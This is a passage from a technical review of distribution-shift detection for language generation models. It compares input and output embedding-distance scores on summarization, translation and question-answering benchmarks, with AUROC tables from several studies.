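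The two scores conflict most awkwardly when the source is unfamiliar and the output is familiar. The same English-German model received the French phrase "Du chant classique pour adolescents" and produced "Klassisches Gesang für Jugendliche", understandable German for "classical singing for teenagers" with a small grammatical error. The output scored 0 on BLEU, presumably because it shared no wording with the reference. The encoder distance was 0.99, even higher than for the copied sentence. A system that relied on the input score would therefore withhold a usable translation, while one that relied on the output score might show it but might also show "Chișinău".

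When the source is familiar but the output is not, only the output score can give a warning. That warning may be false, since an accurate summary can be written in an unusual style.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

Ren and colleagues treat the distance of an embedding as an estimate of epistemic uncertainty, and perplexity as an estimate of aleatoric uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of training data, and more data would reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the task itself, and remains however much data there is.

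Two of Vazhentsev and colleagues' examples show the difference. "So what?" was a fairly ordinary source for the English-German model, with an encoder distance of 0.39, but its probability-based uncertainty was 0.99. That makes sense for a short colloquial phrase with many possible translations. The copied French sentence had a high encoder distance and low probability-based uncertainty.

The correspondence is only approximate, however. A model that lacks relevant training data should often be unsure about the next word, so perplexity can also reflect epistemic uncertainty. The distinction also does not help to choose between the input and output scores, because both are distances from training data.

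### How tightly the source determines the output

Hofmann and colleagues argue that translation and summarization differ in aleatoric uncertainty, because the source strictly limits the words and grammar of a translation, while several quite different summaries can be equally valid. *Neural Text Summarization* likewise criticises automatically collected summarization datasets for leaving the task underconstrained.

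Hofmann and colleagues use this argument to explain why perplexity is competitive with distance scores in translation but not in summarization. It may also bear on the choice between input and output scores. If the source nearly determines the translation, the output embedding will mostly repeat information from the source, and the output score will add little. In summarization, more outputs are possible and more kinds of error can occur, so the output score may add more. This would fit Ren and colleagues' results, but greater variety could also weaken the output score. If good summaries vary more, the Gaussian fitted to them is wider, and a bad summary stands out less.

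The output score may stop working on tasks whose outputs vary too little. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue this about mathematics in *Embedding Trajectory for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Mathematical Reasoning*. The sum 1 + 3 and the integral of x from 1 to 3 come from very different areas of mathematics, but both equal 4. Different answers also share most of their tokens, since all numbers use the same ten digits and a few symbols. Wang and colleagues counted 107 distinct tokens in 5,234 tokens of algebra answers, compared with 1,832 in 5,000 tokens of translations and 1,970 in 5,000 tokens of summaries. They call the resulting overlap between output embeddings "pattern collapse" and say that it does not occur in translation or summarization.

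Their experiments support a weaker version of this claim. They trained two decoder-only models, Llama2-7B and GPT2-XL, on simple arithmetic word problems, then tested whether distances could detect harder mathematics (far shift) and other sets of word problems (near shift).

| Model and shift | AUROC, input distance | AUROC, output distance |
|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B, far | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| Llama2-7B, near | 0.60 | 0.45 |
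| GPT2-XL, far | 0.86 | 0.78 |
| GPT2-XL, near | 0.83 | 0.79 |

Output distance did worse every time, but its four values would all be about 0.5 if the outputs had collapsed to a single point. One likely reason they are not is that the hidden states behind the answer "4" still depend on the question, even when the token is the same.

Input distance was also unreliable. Using a separate sentence encoder, Wang and colleagues found that "2+3+4=?" was more similar to "x^2*y^3*x^4=?" than to "8-0+9=?", so the embeddings were not capturing the mathematics. Longer outputs did not solve the problem either. When they used full worked solutions instead of bare answers, the AUROC for telling one branch of mathematics from another ranged from 0.40 to 0.92.

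The argument may partly apply to T5's question answering, where the reference answers average only three or four tokens. These answers are often names rather than numbers, so they vary more than arithmetic answers but much less than summaries. The output score would probably be weaker there.

### Why low density does not mean a bad output

Low density and bad output often go together, but neither implies the other.

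Low density does not guarantee a bad output. The translated French phrase is one example, and the same can happen with whole datasets. Both of Ren and colleagues' RMD scores tend to rank newstest2014, a set of news sentences, as less familiar than held-out text from the training domain. Yet their model translated newstest2014 better by BLEURT (0.73 against 0.67), though slightly worse by BLEU.

An output can also be wrong without having low density. *Lexical Repetitions Lead to Rote Learning* (2023) describes an article about the investigation of the January 6 attack on the US Capitol. The model-written summaries all referred instead to an investigation of Russian meddling in the 2016 election, which XSum's reference summaries mention several times. The error made the summaries more like the training data, so an output score could easily rate them as more familiar than a correct summary.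 Reversing the verdict in a court report may change only one word in 26, which could leave the average of the decoder states almost unchanged.

The reference summaries are not a reliable standard of accuracy. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022) cites an analysis in which more than 70% of XSum's reference summaries contained information that was not in the article. A summary with invented details may therefore be typical of the text used to fit the output Gaussian.

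Density can still predict quality in a mixed set of texts, because models do worse on average on unfamiliar datasets. But within XSum alone, Ren and colleagues found almost no correlation between either RMD score and the human ratings. A system that receives only BBC articles would therefore gain little by using either score to decide when to abstain, even if that score works well on a mixture of news and chat.

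## First shift-detection tests with PEGASUS and a translation Transformer

The idea that output scores suit summarization and input scores suit translation comes from one set of tests, which Ren and colleagues presented at a NeurIPS workshop in 2022. They mentioned the pattern only in passing. Their main aim was to show that scores based on hidden states detect shift better than perplexity does, and their results support that far more strongly than they support using different scores for the two tasks.

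For summarization, they fine-tuned PEGASUS-large on XSum and fitted the Gaussians on 10,000 XSum examples and 10,000 C4 documents. They then compared XSum's test articles with five other datasets. For translation, they trained a Transformer-base for two million steps on WMT15 English-French data and fitted the Gaussians on 100,000 sentence pairs from WMT15 and 100,000 from ParaCrawl. The nine shifted sets were newstest2014; newsdiscussdev2015 and newsdiscusstest2015, which contain online discussions of the news; the law, medical, Koran, IT and subtitle texts; and MTNT, a set of noisy Reddit comments.

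The two experiments differ in more than the task. PEGASUS is a large pretrained model that processes whole articles, while the translation model is small, had no pretraining and processes single sentences. The background corpora also differ, and each Gaussian was fitted to about 10 examples per dimension for summarization and 195 for translation. If the two experiments favour different scores, any of these differences could be the reason.

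### Summarization

Each AUROC in the table compares one shifted dataset with the XSum test articles.

| Score | CNN/DailyMail (near) | Newsroom (near) | Reddit TIFU (far) | ForumSum (far) | SAMSum (far) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input MD | 0.651 | 0.799 | 0.974 | 0.977 | 0.995 |
| Output MD | 0.944 | 0.933 | 0.985 | 0.973 | 0.985 |
| Input RMD | 0.828 | 0.930 | 0.998 | 0.997 | 0.999 |
| Output RMD | 0.958 | 0.962 | 0.998 | 0.993 | 0.998 |
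| Input binary logit | 0.997 | 0.959 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.998 |
| Output binary logit | 0.989 | 0.982 | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.997 |
| Perplexity | 0.424 | 0.665 | 0.909 | 0.800 | 0.851 |

The output score's lead over the input score is largest on CNN/DailyMail with plain MD. Given one article from that dataset and one from XSum, the input score ranks them correctly 65% of the time and the output score 94%. With RMD the figures are 83% and 96%, and with binary logits the input score is slightly ahead. On Newsroom the output score is ahead with all three measures, but its lead shrinks from 13.4 percentage points with MD to 3.2 with RMD and 2.3 with binary logits.

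On far shift, the input and output scores perform almost equally well. Every score based on hidden states reaches at least 0.973, and the input and output versions never differ by more than 0.011, with the input version usually higher when they do differ. (Hofmann and colleagues report that one of the three far datasets, ForumSum, has since been retracted.) The output score's advantage in summarization is therefore limited to news from other publishers, and it is large only with the two Gaussian scores.

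The binary-logit result on CNN/DailyMail also shows that input MD is weak there because of the Gaussian, not the encoder. Both scores use the same 1,024 numbers per article, and a weighted sum of them separates CNN/DailyMail from XSum almost perfectly. The classifier was trained without any labelled CNN/DailyMail articles, though C4 probably contains some articles from these or similar publishers, which would help.

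An AUROC of 0.997 is still surprising for two datasets that share nearly the same vocabulary with the XSum training articles. The classifier may be using traces of how each dataset was collected and formatted. Such traces affected the OOD score in one of Ren and colleagues' examples, where they removed one sentence at a time from a Newsroom article and recomputed the score. If the score fell, the removed sentence had been making the article look unfamiliar. These sentences were tweets with emojis, left over from scraping the web page, while the main text made the article look more familiar. If such leftovers are common, a detector can separate two news datasets without picking up any difference in their reporting.

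### Separating near shift from far shift

AUROC cannot show whether a score places CNN/DailyMail articles closer to the training domain than SAMSum chat dialogues, because it compares each shifted dataset only with the in-domain XSum articles. Suppose every XSum article scores 1 and every SAMSum dialogue scores 10. Both shifted datasets then have an AUROC of 1 whether every CNN/DailyMail article scores 3 or 10.

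Ren and colleagues therefore plotted the distributions of the scores. The two news datasets lie between XSum and the three far datasets when scored with RMD, but the near and far datasets largely overlap when scored with binary logits. Binary logits are thus the best measure for detecting that an article is not from the BBC, but worse than RMD for measuring how different it is.

A developer may want a summarizer to handle other publishers' news but abstain on chat dialogues, which requires a score that rises gradually with the degree of shift. Ren and colleagues suggest that RMD may suit such uses better. They do not explain the difference, but one likely cause is that the binary logit rises in only one direction, whereas RMD can rise in many.

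### Translation

In the next table, "in" is the input score and "out" the output score.

| Test set | MD in | MD out | RMD in | RMD out | Logit in | Logit out | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| newstest2014 | 0.534 | 0.609 | 0.798 | 0.786 | 0.864 | 0.822 | 0.570 |
| newsdiscussdev2015 | 0.671 | 0.733 | 0.866 | 0.858 | 0.904 | 0.860 | 0.496 |
| newsdiscusstest2015 | 0.670 | 0.739 | 0.863 | 0.861 | 0.904 | 0.865 | 0.494 |
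| Law | 0.511 | 0.482 | 0.389 | 0.355 | 0.485 | 0.507 | 0.392 |
| Medical | 0.704 | 0.784 | 0.840 | 0.845 | 0.813 | 0.783 | 0.363 |
| Koran | 0.737 | 0.838 | 0.957 | 0.939 | 0.963 | 0.942 | 0.657 |
| IT | 0.828 | 0.900 | 0.959 | 0.951 | 0.928 | 0.890 | 0.343 |
| Subtitles | 0.900 | 0.935 | 0.969 | 0.959 | 0.950 | 0.910 | 0.359 |
| MTNT | 0.668 | 0.794 | 0.943 | 0.922 | 0.963 | 0.931 | 0.633 |

With plain MD, the output score leads on eight of the nine sets, by 0.035 to 0.126, which is the opposite of the claim about translation. With RMD, the input score leads on eight sets, but only by 0.002 to 0.034, and the output score leads by 0.005 on medical text. The 0.034 lead is on the law texts, where both RMD scores fall below 0.5 because the texts closely resemble the training data. The input's largest lead on the other sets is 0.021. Only binary logits give the input a clear advantage, of 0.021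 to 0.044 on every set except law.

The averages over the eight sets other than law are:

| Measure | Input score | Output score |
|---|---|---|
| MD | 0.714 | 0.792 |
| RMD | 0.899 | 0.890 |
| Binary logit | 0.911 | 0.875 |

In translation, subtracting the distance to the background raises the input score's average by about 0.19 and the output score's by only 0.10. On CNN/DailyMail, the gains are 0.177 and 0.014. The output score starts ahead in both tasks, and the input score gains enough to overtake it in translation but not in near-shift summarization. The apparent difference between the tasks therefore depends at least partly on the subtraction.

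Ren and colleagues' explanation is that bad outputs look unlike reference outputs. If so, the output score should lead in both tasks, and with plain MD it generally does. The plain MD results therefore also fit this explanation better than Ren and colleagues' own claim does.

Ren and colleagues give no uncertainty intervals for these AUROCs, so the small gaps are hard to interpret. With 1,000 sentences in each set, an AUROC of 0.86 would have a standard error of roughly 0.008. Outside law, four of input RMD's seven leads over output RMD are about that size or smaller. The error in the difference between the two scores may be lower, since both are computed for the same sentences. Hofmann and colleagues reran the comparison in 2026, with partly different results, and report standard deviations of 0.002 to 0.023 across data splits for RMD on these translation sets.

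In translation, the input's RMD score is ahead on nearly every set. This consistency is weaker evidence than it would be if the gaps were independent, because every AUROC for a given score uses the same in-domain sentences and fitted Gaussians, so one unusual sample could shift them all in the same direction. The input's lead may well be real for this model and background, but it is too small to matter much in practice.

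### Replacing ParaCrawl with C4 sentences

To test whether the choice of background matters, Ren and colleagues split C4 documents into sentences and used these in place of ParaCrawl. They found similar detection performance and concluded that the method is robust. For the method as a whole that is fair, since no average below changes by more than about 0.04. But the input's lead disappears. The averages again leave out law:

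| Measure | Background | Input score | Output score | Sets where the output leads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMD | ParaCrawl | 0.899 | 0.890 | 1 of 8 |
| RMD | C4 sentences | 0.911 | 0.911 | 2 of 8 |
| Binary logit | ParaCrawl | 0.911 | 0.875 | 0 of 8 |
| Binary logit | C4 sentences | 0.914 | 0.916 | 5 of 8 |

With RMD and C4 sentences, the output score's AUROC is higher than the input score's by 0.034 on medical text and 0.023 on IT text. On the other six sets, the input score leads by only 0.001 to 0.015. The change on medical and IT text comes almost entirely from the input score, whose AUROC falls from 0.959 to 0.924 on IT text and from 0.840 to 0.811 on medical text. The output score's AUROC changes by at most 0.004 on either set.

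One possible reason is that ParaCrawl contains more text about software and medical products than C4. IT and medical sentences would then lie closer to the ParaCrawl background, which would raise their RMD and make them easier to detect. That would explain why the input score declines, but not why the output score holds steady.

The effect is stronger with binary logits. The input score's average lead of 0.036, which was the best evidence for preferring input scores in translation, becomes a deficit of 0.002. A developer who tested with ParaCrawl would have chosen the input score, but testing with C4 sentences would have given them no reason to prefer either score.

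Ren and colleagues did not report a similar swap for summarization, so we don't know how much those results depend on the background. The output's lead on near shift does not depend entirely on the choice of background, though, because it is largest with plain MD, which uses no background.

### Perplexity as a shift detector

Perplexity has an AUROC of 0.424 on CNN/DailyMail, so it tends to rank the two news datasets in the wrong order. In about 58 of 100 pairs, PEGASUS assigns lower perplexity to its summary of the CNN/DailyMail article than to its summary of the BBC article. A system that abstained when perplexity was high would tend to reject articles from the training domain first.

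Perplexity does better on the far datasets, with AUROCs of 0.80 to 0.91, though the scores based on hidden states are much closer to 1. In translation, its AUROC is below 0.5 on six of the nine sets. It is close to chance on the two sets of news discussions but clearly reversed on IT text, at 0.343, because the model tends to assign lower perplexity to the unfamiliar sentences. Flipping the sign would help on IT text but hurt equally on the Koran, where the AUROC is 0.657, and a developer would not know in advance which kind of text to expect.

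Copying may be part of the explanation for CNN/DailyMail, because it keeps perplexity low whether or not the article is familiar. Ren and colleagues print the three summaries from that dataset that ranked best on a combination of low perplexity and low output RMD, and all three copy heavily from their articles. The summary about the Rangers football manager is a photo caption copied word for word, the one about Bayern Munich's injured players ends with two captions run together, and the one about headlights is the article's opening sentence with a few words changed. These examples come from the extreme end of the ranking, so they cannot show how often PEGASUS copies.

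Sampling does not make perplexity a reliable detector of near shift. When Ren and colleagues averaged perplexity over ten outputs, generated with parts of the network randomly switched off, the AUROC on CNN/DailyMail rose only to 0.497.

They also tried three external tools for judging outputs. For summaries, they used a natural language inference (NLI) model, which checks whether the article supports the summary. For translations, they used COMET, which was trained on human ratings, and Prism, which computes perplexity with a separate translation model trained on 99.8 million sentence pairs in 39 languages. These tools detected shift poorly, with AUROCs from 0.435 to 0.743, but that isn't evidence against them as measures of quality.

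## Shift-detection tests on BART, mBART and T5

With plain MD, the output score did better in most of Ren and colleagues' tests. Vazhentsev and colleagues also used plain MD, with no background correction, but found nearly the opposite. The input score did better in all eight of their translation settings and all six of their question-answering settings, often by a wide margin, while the two scores were usually close in summarization.

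They mainly aimed to show that a distance that takes little compute could replace ensembles for detecting shift. The full comparison of encoder and decoder is in the appendices, and the curves in the main text show only encoder distances.

### Models, shifts and the robust distance

For translation, Vazhentsev and colleagues fine-tuned mBART from English to German on WMT17 and from English to Russian on WMT20, with five training runs each. For summarization, they fine-tuned a separate BART-base model on each of four datasets: XSum, AESLC (emails summarized by their subject lines), Debate (arguments summarized by the debate topic) and Movie Reviews (critics' opinions of a film summarized by their consensus). For each model, the other three datasets served as the shifted data.

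The question-answering tests used a T5-small already trained to answer questions from memory, without further fine-tuning. The in-domain questions came from Simple Questions or from the English version of RuBQ 2.0, a Russian dataset with machine-translated questions. "In-domain" therefore has a weaker meaning for T5, since it refers to the questions that the Gaussian describes rather than to the model's own training data.

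The shifts follow *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction* (Malinin and Gales, 2020), a paper on ensembles for translation and speech recognition. Some replace the in-domain texts with texts from another dataset. For translation, these are Reddit comments, French sentences and audiobook transcripts from LibriSpeech, a speech recognition dataset. For question answering, they are Russian questions and more complex English questions from Mintaka. The other shifts randomly shuffle the tokens of each in-domain source text.

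Besides MD, Vazhentsev and colleagues tested a variant called robust density estimation (RDE). RDE first uses principal component analysis to keep only the directions in which the embeddings vary most. It then looks for the most compact subset of the training embeddings, meaning the one whose covariance matrix has the smallest determinant. It computes the mean and covariance from that subset alone, so a few odd training texts cannot inflate the covariance. The score is the Mahalanobis distance in the reduced space.

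Discarding directions can also remove evidence of a shift. If a discarded direction has a variance of 0.01, a deviation of 0.5 along it adds 0.5²/0.01 = 25 to the plain MD and nothing to RDE.

### Translation

The last column of the table gives a score based on sequence probability. This score is closely related to perplexity and rises when the model assigns low probability to its own candidate translations. All values are AUROCs.

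| Model and shift | MD, encoder | MD, decoder | RDE, encoder | RDE, decoder | Sequence probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German, shuffled | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| German, French input | 0.92 | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.37 |
| German, LibriSpeech | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| German, Reddit | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Russian, shuffled | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.97 | 0.38 | 0.88 |
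| Russian, French input | 0.74 | 0.47 | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.87 |
| Russian, LibriSpeech | 0.86 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.97 |
| Russian, Reddit | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.43 | 0.79 |

With MD, the encoder leads in all eight settings, by 0.06 to 0.27 and by 0.15 on average. With RDE, it also leads in all eight, by 0.27 on average. The MD scores have standard deviations of at most 0.04 across random seeds, so differences between training runs are unlikely to explain the pattern.

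Even sequence probability, which needs no Gaussian, detects the shift better than the decoder distance in five of the eight settings, including all four for the Russian model. It also beats the encoder's MD in three of those four. Vazhentsev and colleagues describe MD as close to optimal on LibriSpeech for both models, but their table gives it 0.86 for the Russian model, well below the 0.97 for sequence probability.

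The Reddit results conflict most directly with the earlier tests. On MTNT, which also consists of Reddit comments, Ren and colleagues' plain MD reached 0.668 for the input and 0.794 for the output, whereas here the encoder is ahead by 0.10 and 0.12. Neither set of figures uses the background correction, so it can't explain the conflict. But the tests also differ in the translation model's size and pretraining, the target languages and the Reddit samples, and possibly in the texts used to fit the output Gaussians.

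### Question answering

| In-domain questions | Shift | MD, encoder | MD, decoder | RDE, encoder | RDE, decoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple Questions | Russian | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.76 |
| Simple Questions | Mintaka | 0.99 | 0.71 | 0.90 | 0.44 |
| Simple Questions | shuffled | 0.96 | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.49 |
| RuBQ | Russian | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.97 |
| RuBQ | Mintaka | 0.87 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.53 |
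| RuBQ | shuffled | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.74 | 0.60 |

The encoder's MD is ahead by 0.13 to 0.30. The decoder does better only once in the table, with RDE on the Russian version of RuBQ. T5's answers to Russian questions can be meaningless word fragments, which should be easy to recognise in the decoder. But that explanation should also apply to the Russian version of Simple Questions, where the decoder's RDE reaches only 0.76.

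The RuBQ figures are somewhat uncertain because Vazhentsev and colleagues do not say which questions they used to fit the Gaussian. The dataset has no training set, only 580 validation and 2,330 test questions. T5-small's hidden states have 512 dimensions, so 580 questions would barely be enough to estimate a covariance matrix. Fitting on the test questions would make them look too familiar and raise the AUROC. Simple Questions has 19,481 training questions and gives the same ranking under MD, so the encoder's lead does not depend on which RuBQ questions they used.

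### Summarization

In this table, each cell gives the encoder's MD first and the decoder's second.

| Training domain | XSum | Emails | Debate | Movie Reviews | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSum | – | 0.99 / 0.98 | 0.98 / 0.95 | 0.87 / 0.95 | 1.00 / 0.97 |
| Emails | 0.96 / 0.96 | – | 0.95 / 0.88 | 0.99 / 0.95 | 1.00 / 0.79 |
| Debate | 0.98 / 0.97 | 0.99 / 0.97 | – | 0.99 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 0.96 |
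| Movie Reviews | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 | – | 1.00 / 1.00 |

The encoder and decoder scores are within 0.04 of each other in 13 of the 16 settings. The largest gap is on shuffled emails, where the encoder reaches 1.00 and the decoder 0.79. A subject line needs only a few topic words, and a shuffled email still contains them, so the model can often write something that looks like a normal subject line. The subject lines were still bad, with ROUGE-2, which measures how many two-word sequences an output shares with the reference, falling from 0.220 on ordinary emails to 0.015 on shuffled ones. This case is evidence against the idea that failures should show in the decoder, because the encoder detected the shuffled emails much better.

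Decoder density clearly outperforms encoder density only when the XSum model receives movie reviews. When the review model receives BBC articles, both detect the shift perfectly. One possible reason for the decoder's lead is that BBC news covers so many topics that its input Gaussian is wide, and reviews fall partly inside it. Reviews are also long, with a mean of 973 tokens, and averaging over so many tokens may hide what is unusual about them.

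With RDE, the XSum model's decoder scores higher than its encoder on every shift: 0.88 against 0.80 on emails, 0.85 against 0.66 on debates, 0.95 against 0.58 on reviews and 0.90 against 0.83 on shuffled articles. For the email and Debate models, the encoder scores higher on every shift, by 0.09 to 0.42. Replacing MD with RDE lowers the XSum encoder's scores far more than the decoder's, so the directions that principal component analysis discards may carry much of the encoder's information about the domain. The robust covariance could also be responsible, because Vazhentsev and colleagues did not test the two changes separately.

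The summarization results don't contradict Ren and colleagues' tests, in which the output score had its large lead on news from other publishers. The shifts here are instead to emails, debates and film reviews, which are all far from BBC news. On far shift, both studies found little difference between the scores under MD.

### Shifts that are visible in the source

Several of these shifts favour the encoder by design. Shuffling changes the source directly but affects the output only through the model's response, which may look ordinary. The same is true of switching to a foreign language. An encoder distance would almost certainly detect the Russian questions in RuBQ, which average 36 tokens while their English versions average 14, presumably because T5's vocabulary breaks Russian words into small pieces.

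Vazhentsev and colleagues chose LibriSpeech to represent spoken language, but the sentences they print from it are all in capitals with no punctuation, such as "NO ITS NOT TOO SOON". The encoder may be detecting the capitals rather than the spoken style. All three German translations they print are also mostly in capitals, while one of the three Russian ones is in ordinary case. That might be why the decoder detects LibriSpeech better for German (0.94) than for Russian (0.75), although six examples are far too few to be sure. A developer could catch French input with a language identifier and capitals with one line of code, so high scores on these shifts are only weak evidence that the same methods would detect subtler ones.

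Without the shuffled, foreign-language and LibriSpeech settings, the encoder still scores higher than the decoder in translation, with 0.72 against 0.60 and 0.75 against 0.65 on Reddit. In question answering, it scores higher on Mintaka by 0.28 and 0.13. In summarization, the two are almost equal, averaging 0.975 for the encoder and 0.968 for the decoder over the twelve remaining settings.

Output length probably explains part of the difference between tasks. T5's reference answers average three or four tokens, and it is hard to tell from a name whether the question was simple or complex. The decoder's MD averages about 0.75 across shifts for T5 and 0.90 for the email model, whose reference subject lines average seven tokens. It averages at least 0.96 for the other three BART models, which have reference summaries of 13 to 29 tokens. Length can't be the whole explanation, because the decoder's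 MD averages only 0.78 for German and 0.65 for Russian, even though the reference translations average 21 to 28 tokens.

### Averages or maxima, last layer or all layers

Vazhentsev and colleagues also varied how they combined the hidden states into one embedding. They averaged each token's states over all layers, rather than using only the last layer, and then took the largest value in each dimension across tokens rather than the mean. They ran this test for translation and question answering but not for summarization. Each cell again gives the encoder's AUROC first.

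| Embedding | German, LibriSpeech | German, Reddit | Russian, LibriSpeech | Russian, Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average, last layer | 1.00 / 0.94 | 0.75 / 0.65 | 0.86 / 0.77 | 0.72 / 0.60 |
| Maximum, last layer | 1.00 / 0.99 | 0.67 / 0.57 | 0.63 / 0.83 | 0.56 / 0.38 |
| Average, all layers | 1.00 / 0.88 | 0.73 / 0.58 | 0.78 / 0.65 | 0.75 / 0.57 |
| Maximum, all layers | 0.98 / 0.97 | 0.54 / 0.59 | 0.13 / 0.45 | 0.40 / 0.37 |

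(The decoder's 0.77 for Russian on LibriSpeech is 0.75 in the main results.)

Vazhentsev and colleagues conclude that averaging over the last layer is the safest choice for both scores. On LibriSpeech, however, taking the maximum instead raises the decoder's AUROC from 0.94 to 0.99 for German and from 0.77 to 0.83 for Russian. With the best embedding for each score, the encoder's lead on LibriSpeech shrinks to 0.01 for German and 0.03 for Russian. On Reddit, its lead remains 0.10 for German and grows to 0.15 for Russian.

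In question answering, no alternative beat the last-layer average for either the encoder or the decoder, and the encoder always scored higher than the decoder. On Mintaka, for example, encoder scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.87 and decoder scores from 0.66 to 0.74. Neither averaging nor taking the maximum can be trained to give more weight to the tokens that matter, which Hofmann and colleagues later addressed with attention pooling.

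### Which outputs the decoder Gaussian describes

It is unclear whether Vazhentsev and colleagues fitted the decoder Gaussian to reference outputs or to outputs the model generated. They write that they average the decoder states over all generated tokens, which describes how they treat a new case but not how they treated the training examples.

*LM-Polygraph* (2023), a later toolkit by many of the same researchers, describes the distance in the same words. In its *Source code for lm_polygraph.stat_calculators.greedy_probs*, the model generates an output for each text and the program stores the decoder states from that generation. *Source code for lm_polygraph.estimators.mahalanobis_distance* computes the distance using the mean and covariance of embeddings from the training set. This suggests that the 2023 experiments used decoded outputs, but the evidence is indirect because the toolkit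 is not the code behind those experiments.

The answer affects how to interpret the decoder's weak results. A Gaussian fitted to decoded outputs describes the model's typical output, including its mistakes, so it would lack the contrast with human writing that Ren and colleagues' output score relies on. For T5, most of those outputs would be wrong, because even a larger version answered only 17% of the in-domain RuBQ questions correctly.

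### Detection without abstention

Vazhentsev and colleagues measured only how well the scores detect shift, and left selective prediction to future work. A score that detects shift well can still be poor at selecting correct answers. The larger T5 model answered 11.6% of Mintaka questions correctly, not much below its 17% on RuBQ. A system that rejected every Mintaka question and accepted every RuBQ question would have an AUROC of 1 for shift detection, but 83% of the answers it showed would be wrong. In *RainProof*, Darrin, Piantanida and Colombo (2023) tested text generators and found that a shift detector can discard inputs the model handles well and keep others it handles badly.

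## How fitting data, background correction and token pooling change the ranking

With plain MD, the output score led in most of Ren and colleagues' tests, while the input score led in most of Vazhentsev and colleagues'. The two studies used different models and mostly different data, so comparing them can't show which difference matters. In 2026, Hofmann and colleagues repeated much of the 2022 experiment with eight ways of scoring each side, mainly to test a new one based on attention pooling. Comparisons within their results come closer to an answer because the model and test data stay the same and only the scoring method changes.

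They again used PEGASUS-large, fine-tuned on XSum, and trained a new Transformer-base for English-French translation. For both tasks they fitted the scores on 100,000 in-domain texts, which is ten times the 2022 number for summarization and the same number for translation. They repeated each test on five splits of the data and report standard deviations. The test sets are the earlier ones without MTNT and the retracted ForumSum. (They also tested a decoder-only model, Pythia-160M, but scored only its input.)

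### Eight methods on the same data

Four of the methods use only in-domain texts: MD, k-nearest neighbours (KNN), Deep SVDD and attention pooling. KNN measures the distance from a new embedding to the k-th closest training embedding. Deep SVDD trains a small network to map the training embeddings into a small sphere, and scores a new embedding by its distance from the centre.

The other four also use background texts, 10,000 from C4 for summarization and 100,000 from ParaCrawl for translation. The four are RMD, the binary logit, Deep SAD (a version of Deep SVDD that pushes background texts away from the centre) and a version of attention pooling trained with background texts. The table gives the mean AUROC over four shifted sets for summarization and eight for translation.

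| Method | Background texts | Summarization, input | Summarization, output | Translation, input | Translation, output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MD | no | 0.884 | 0.860 | 0.710 | 0.715 |
| KNN | no | 0.804 | 0.885 | 0.710 | 0.744 |
| Deep SVDD | no | 0.916 | 0.883 | 0.697 | 0.692 |
| Attention pooling | no | 0.989 | 0.964 | 0.748 | 0.774 |
| RMD | yes | 0.933 | 0.975 | 0.792 | 0.791 |
| Binary logit | yes | 0.997 | 0.995 | 0.847 | 0.848 |
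| Deep SAD | yes | 0.997 | 0.992 | 0.864 | 0.719 |
| Attention pooling | yes | 0.999 | 0.998 | 0.883 | 0.875 |

Whether input or output scores are better depends on the method. In summarization, output scores are better with KNN and RMD, and input scores are better with the other six methods, though by 0.005 or less in three of them. In translation, each is better with four methods, and most of the gaps are under 0.01. Only RMD reproduces the 2022 pattern, in which output scores are better for summarization and input scores are better for translation, and its 0.001 gap in translation is too small to be meaningful. Attention pooling without background texts reverses the pattern, with input scores ahead by 0.025 in summarization and output scores ahead by 0.026 in translation.

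The largest gap in the table is probably due more to the method than to the encoder and decoder. Deep SAD reaches 0.864 on the translation model's encoder states but only 0.719 on its decoder states. Logistic regression reaches 0.848 on the same decoder states, so they do contain information that separates the datasets, and Deep SAD fails to find it.

The translation means include the law texts, which arguably should not count as shifted because they closely resemble the training data. Without them, MD gives 0.725 for both input and output, and RMD gives about 0.86 for both. With attention pooling, the output still leads, at 0.802 against 0.765 for the input. That lead comes mainly from the three news sets, where it ranges from 0.059 to 0.081, and from the subtitles.

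The choice of metric can also change the ranking. In translation, MD has a slightly higher AUROC on the output side but a better FPR95 on the input side (80% against 84%). Neither is much use as a filter. Even with the best translation score that doesn't use background texts, 70% of the shifted sentences are still accepted at the FPR95 cut-off.

### What subtracting the background does

In summarization, the background correction reverses the ranking of input and output. Going from MD to RMD raises the output's mean AUROC by 0.115 and the input's by only 0.048, so an input lead of 0.024 becomes an output lead of 0.043. Almost all of this change occurs on near shift. On CNN/DailyMail, the output score rises from 0.627 to 0.934 and the input score from 0.690 to 0.814. In 2022, the correction helped the input much more than the output on the same dataset, so it does not consistently favour either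 one.

In translation, the correction raises the mean AUROC of both the input and output scores by about 0.08, but it lowers AUROC on some test sets. The input score's AUROC rises from 0.745 to 0.962 on the Koran and from 0.491 to 0.848 on newstest2014. It falls from 0.933 to 0.882 on IT text, from 0.786 to 0.672 on medical text and from 0.605 to 0.301 on law. The output score's AUROC rises and falls on the same sets.

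That result is hard to explain by what ParaCrawl contains, because in Ren and colleagues' tests, subtracting the ParaCrawl distance raised the input's AUROC on IT text from 0.828 to 0.959. The same corpus and test domain had opposite effects with two translation models of the same size. The effect of a background therefore depends on how the model represents it, so a developer would have to measure it for each model.

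RMD also needs a lot of background text to fit its second covariance matrix, whereas methods that learn a boundary need only a handful of documents to start. Hofmann and colleagues found that on Reddit TIFU and SAMSum, every method except RMD achieved near-perfect detection with as few as eight background documents.

### From Mahalanobis distance to attention pooling

Attention pooling replaces the single average with several weighted averages, each giving the most weight to different tokens, to preserve differences that a single average hides. It is easiest to understand as a change to MD.

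MD is a sum of squared projections. For an embedding z with d dimensions, there are d vectors q₁ to q_d such that:

MD(z) = (q₁ᵀz − q₁ᵀμ)² + … + (q_dᵀz − q_dᵀμ)²

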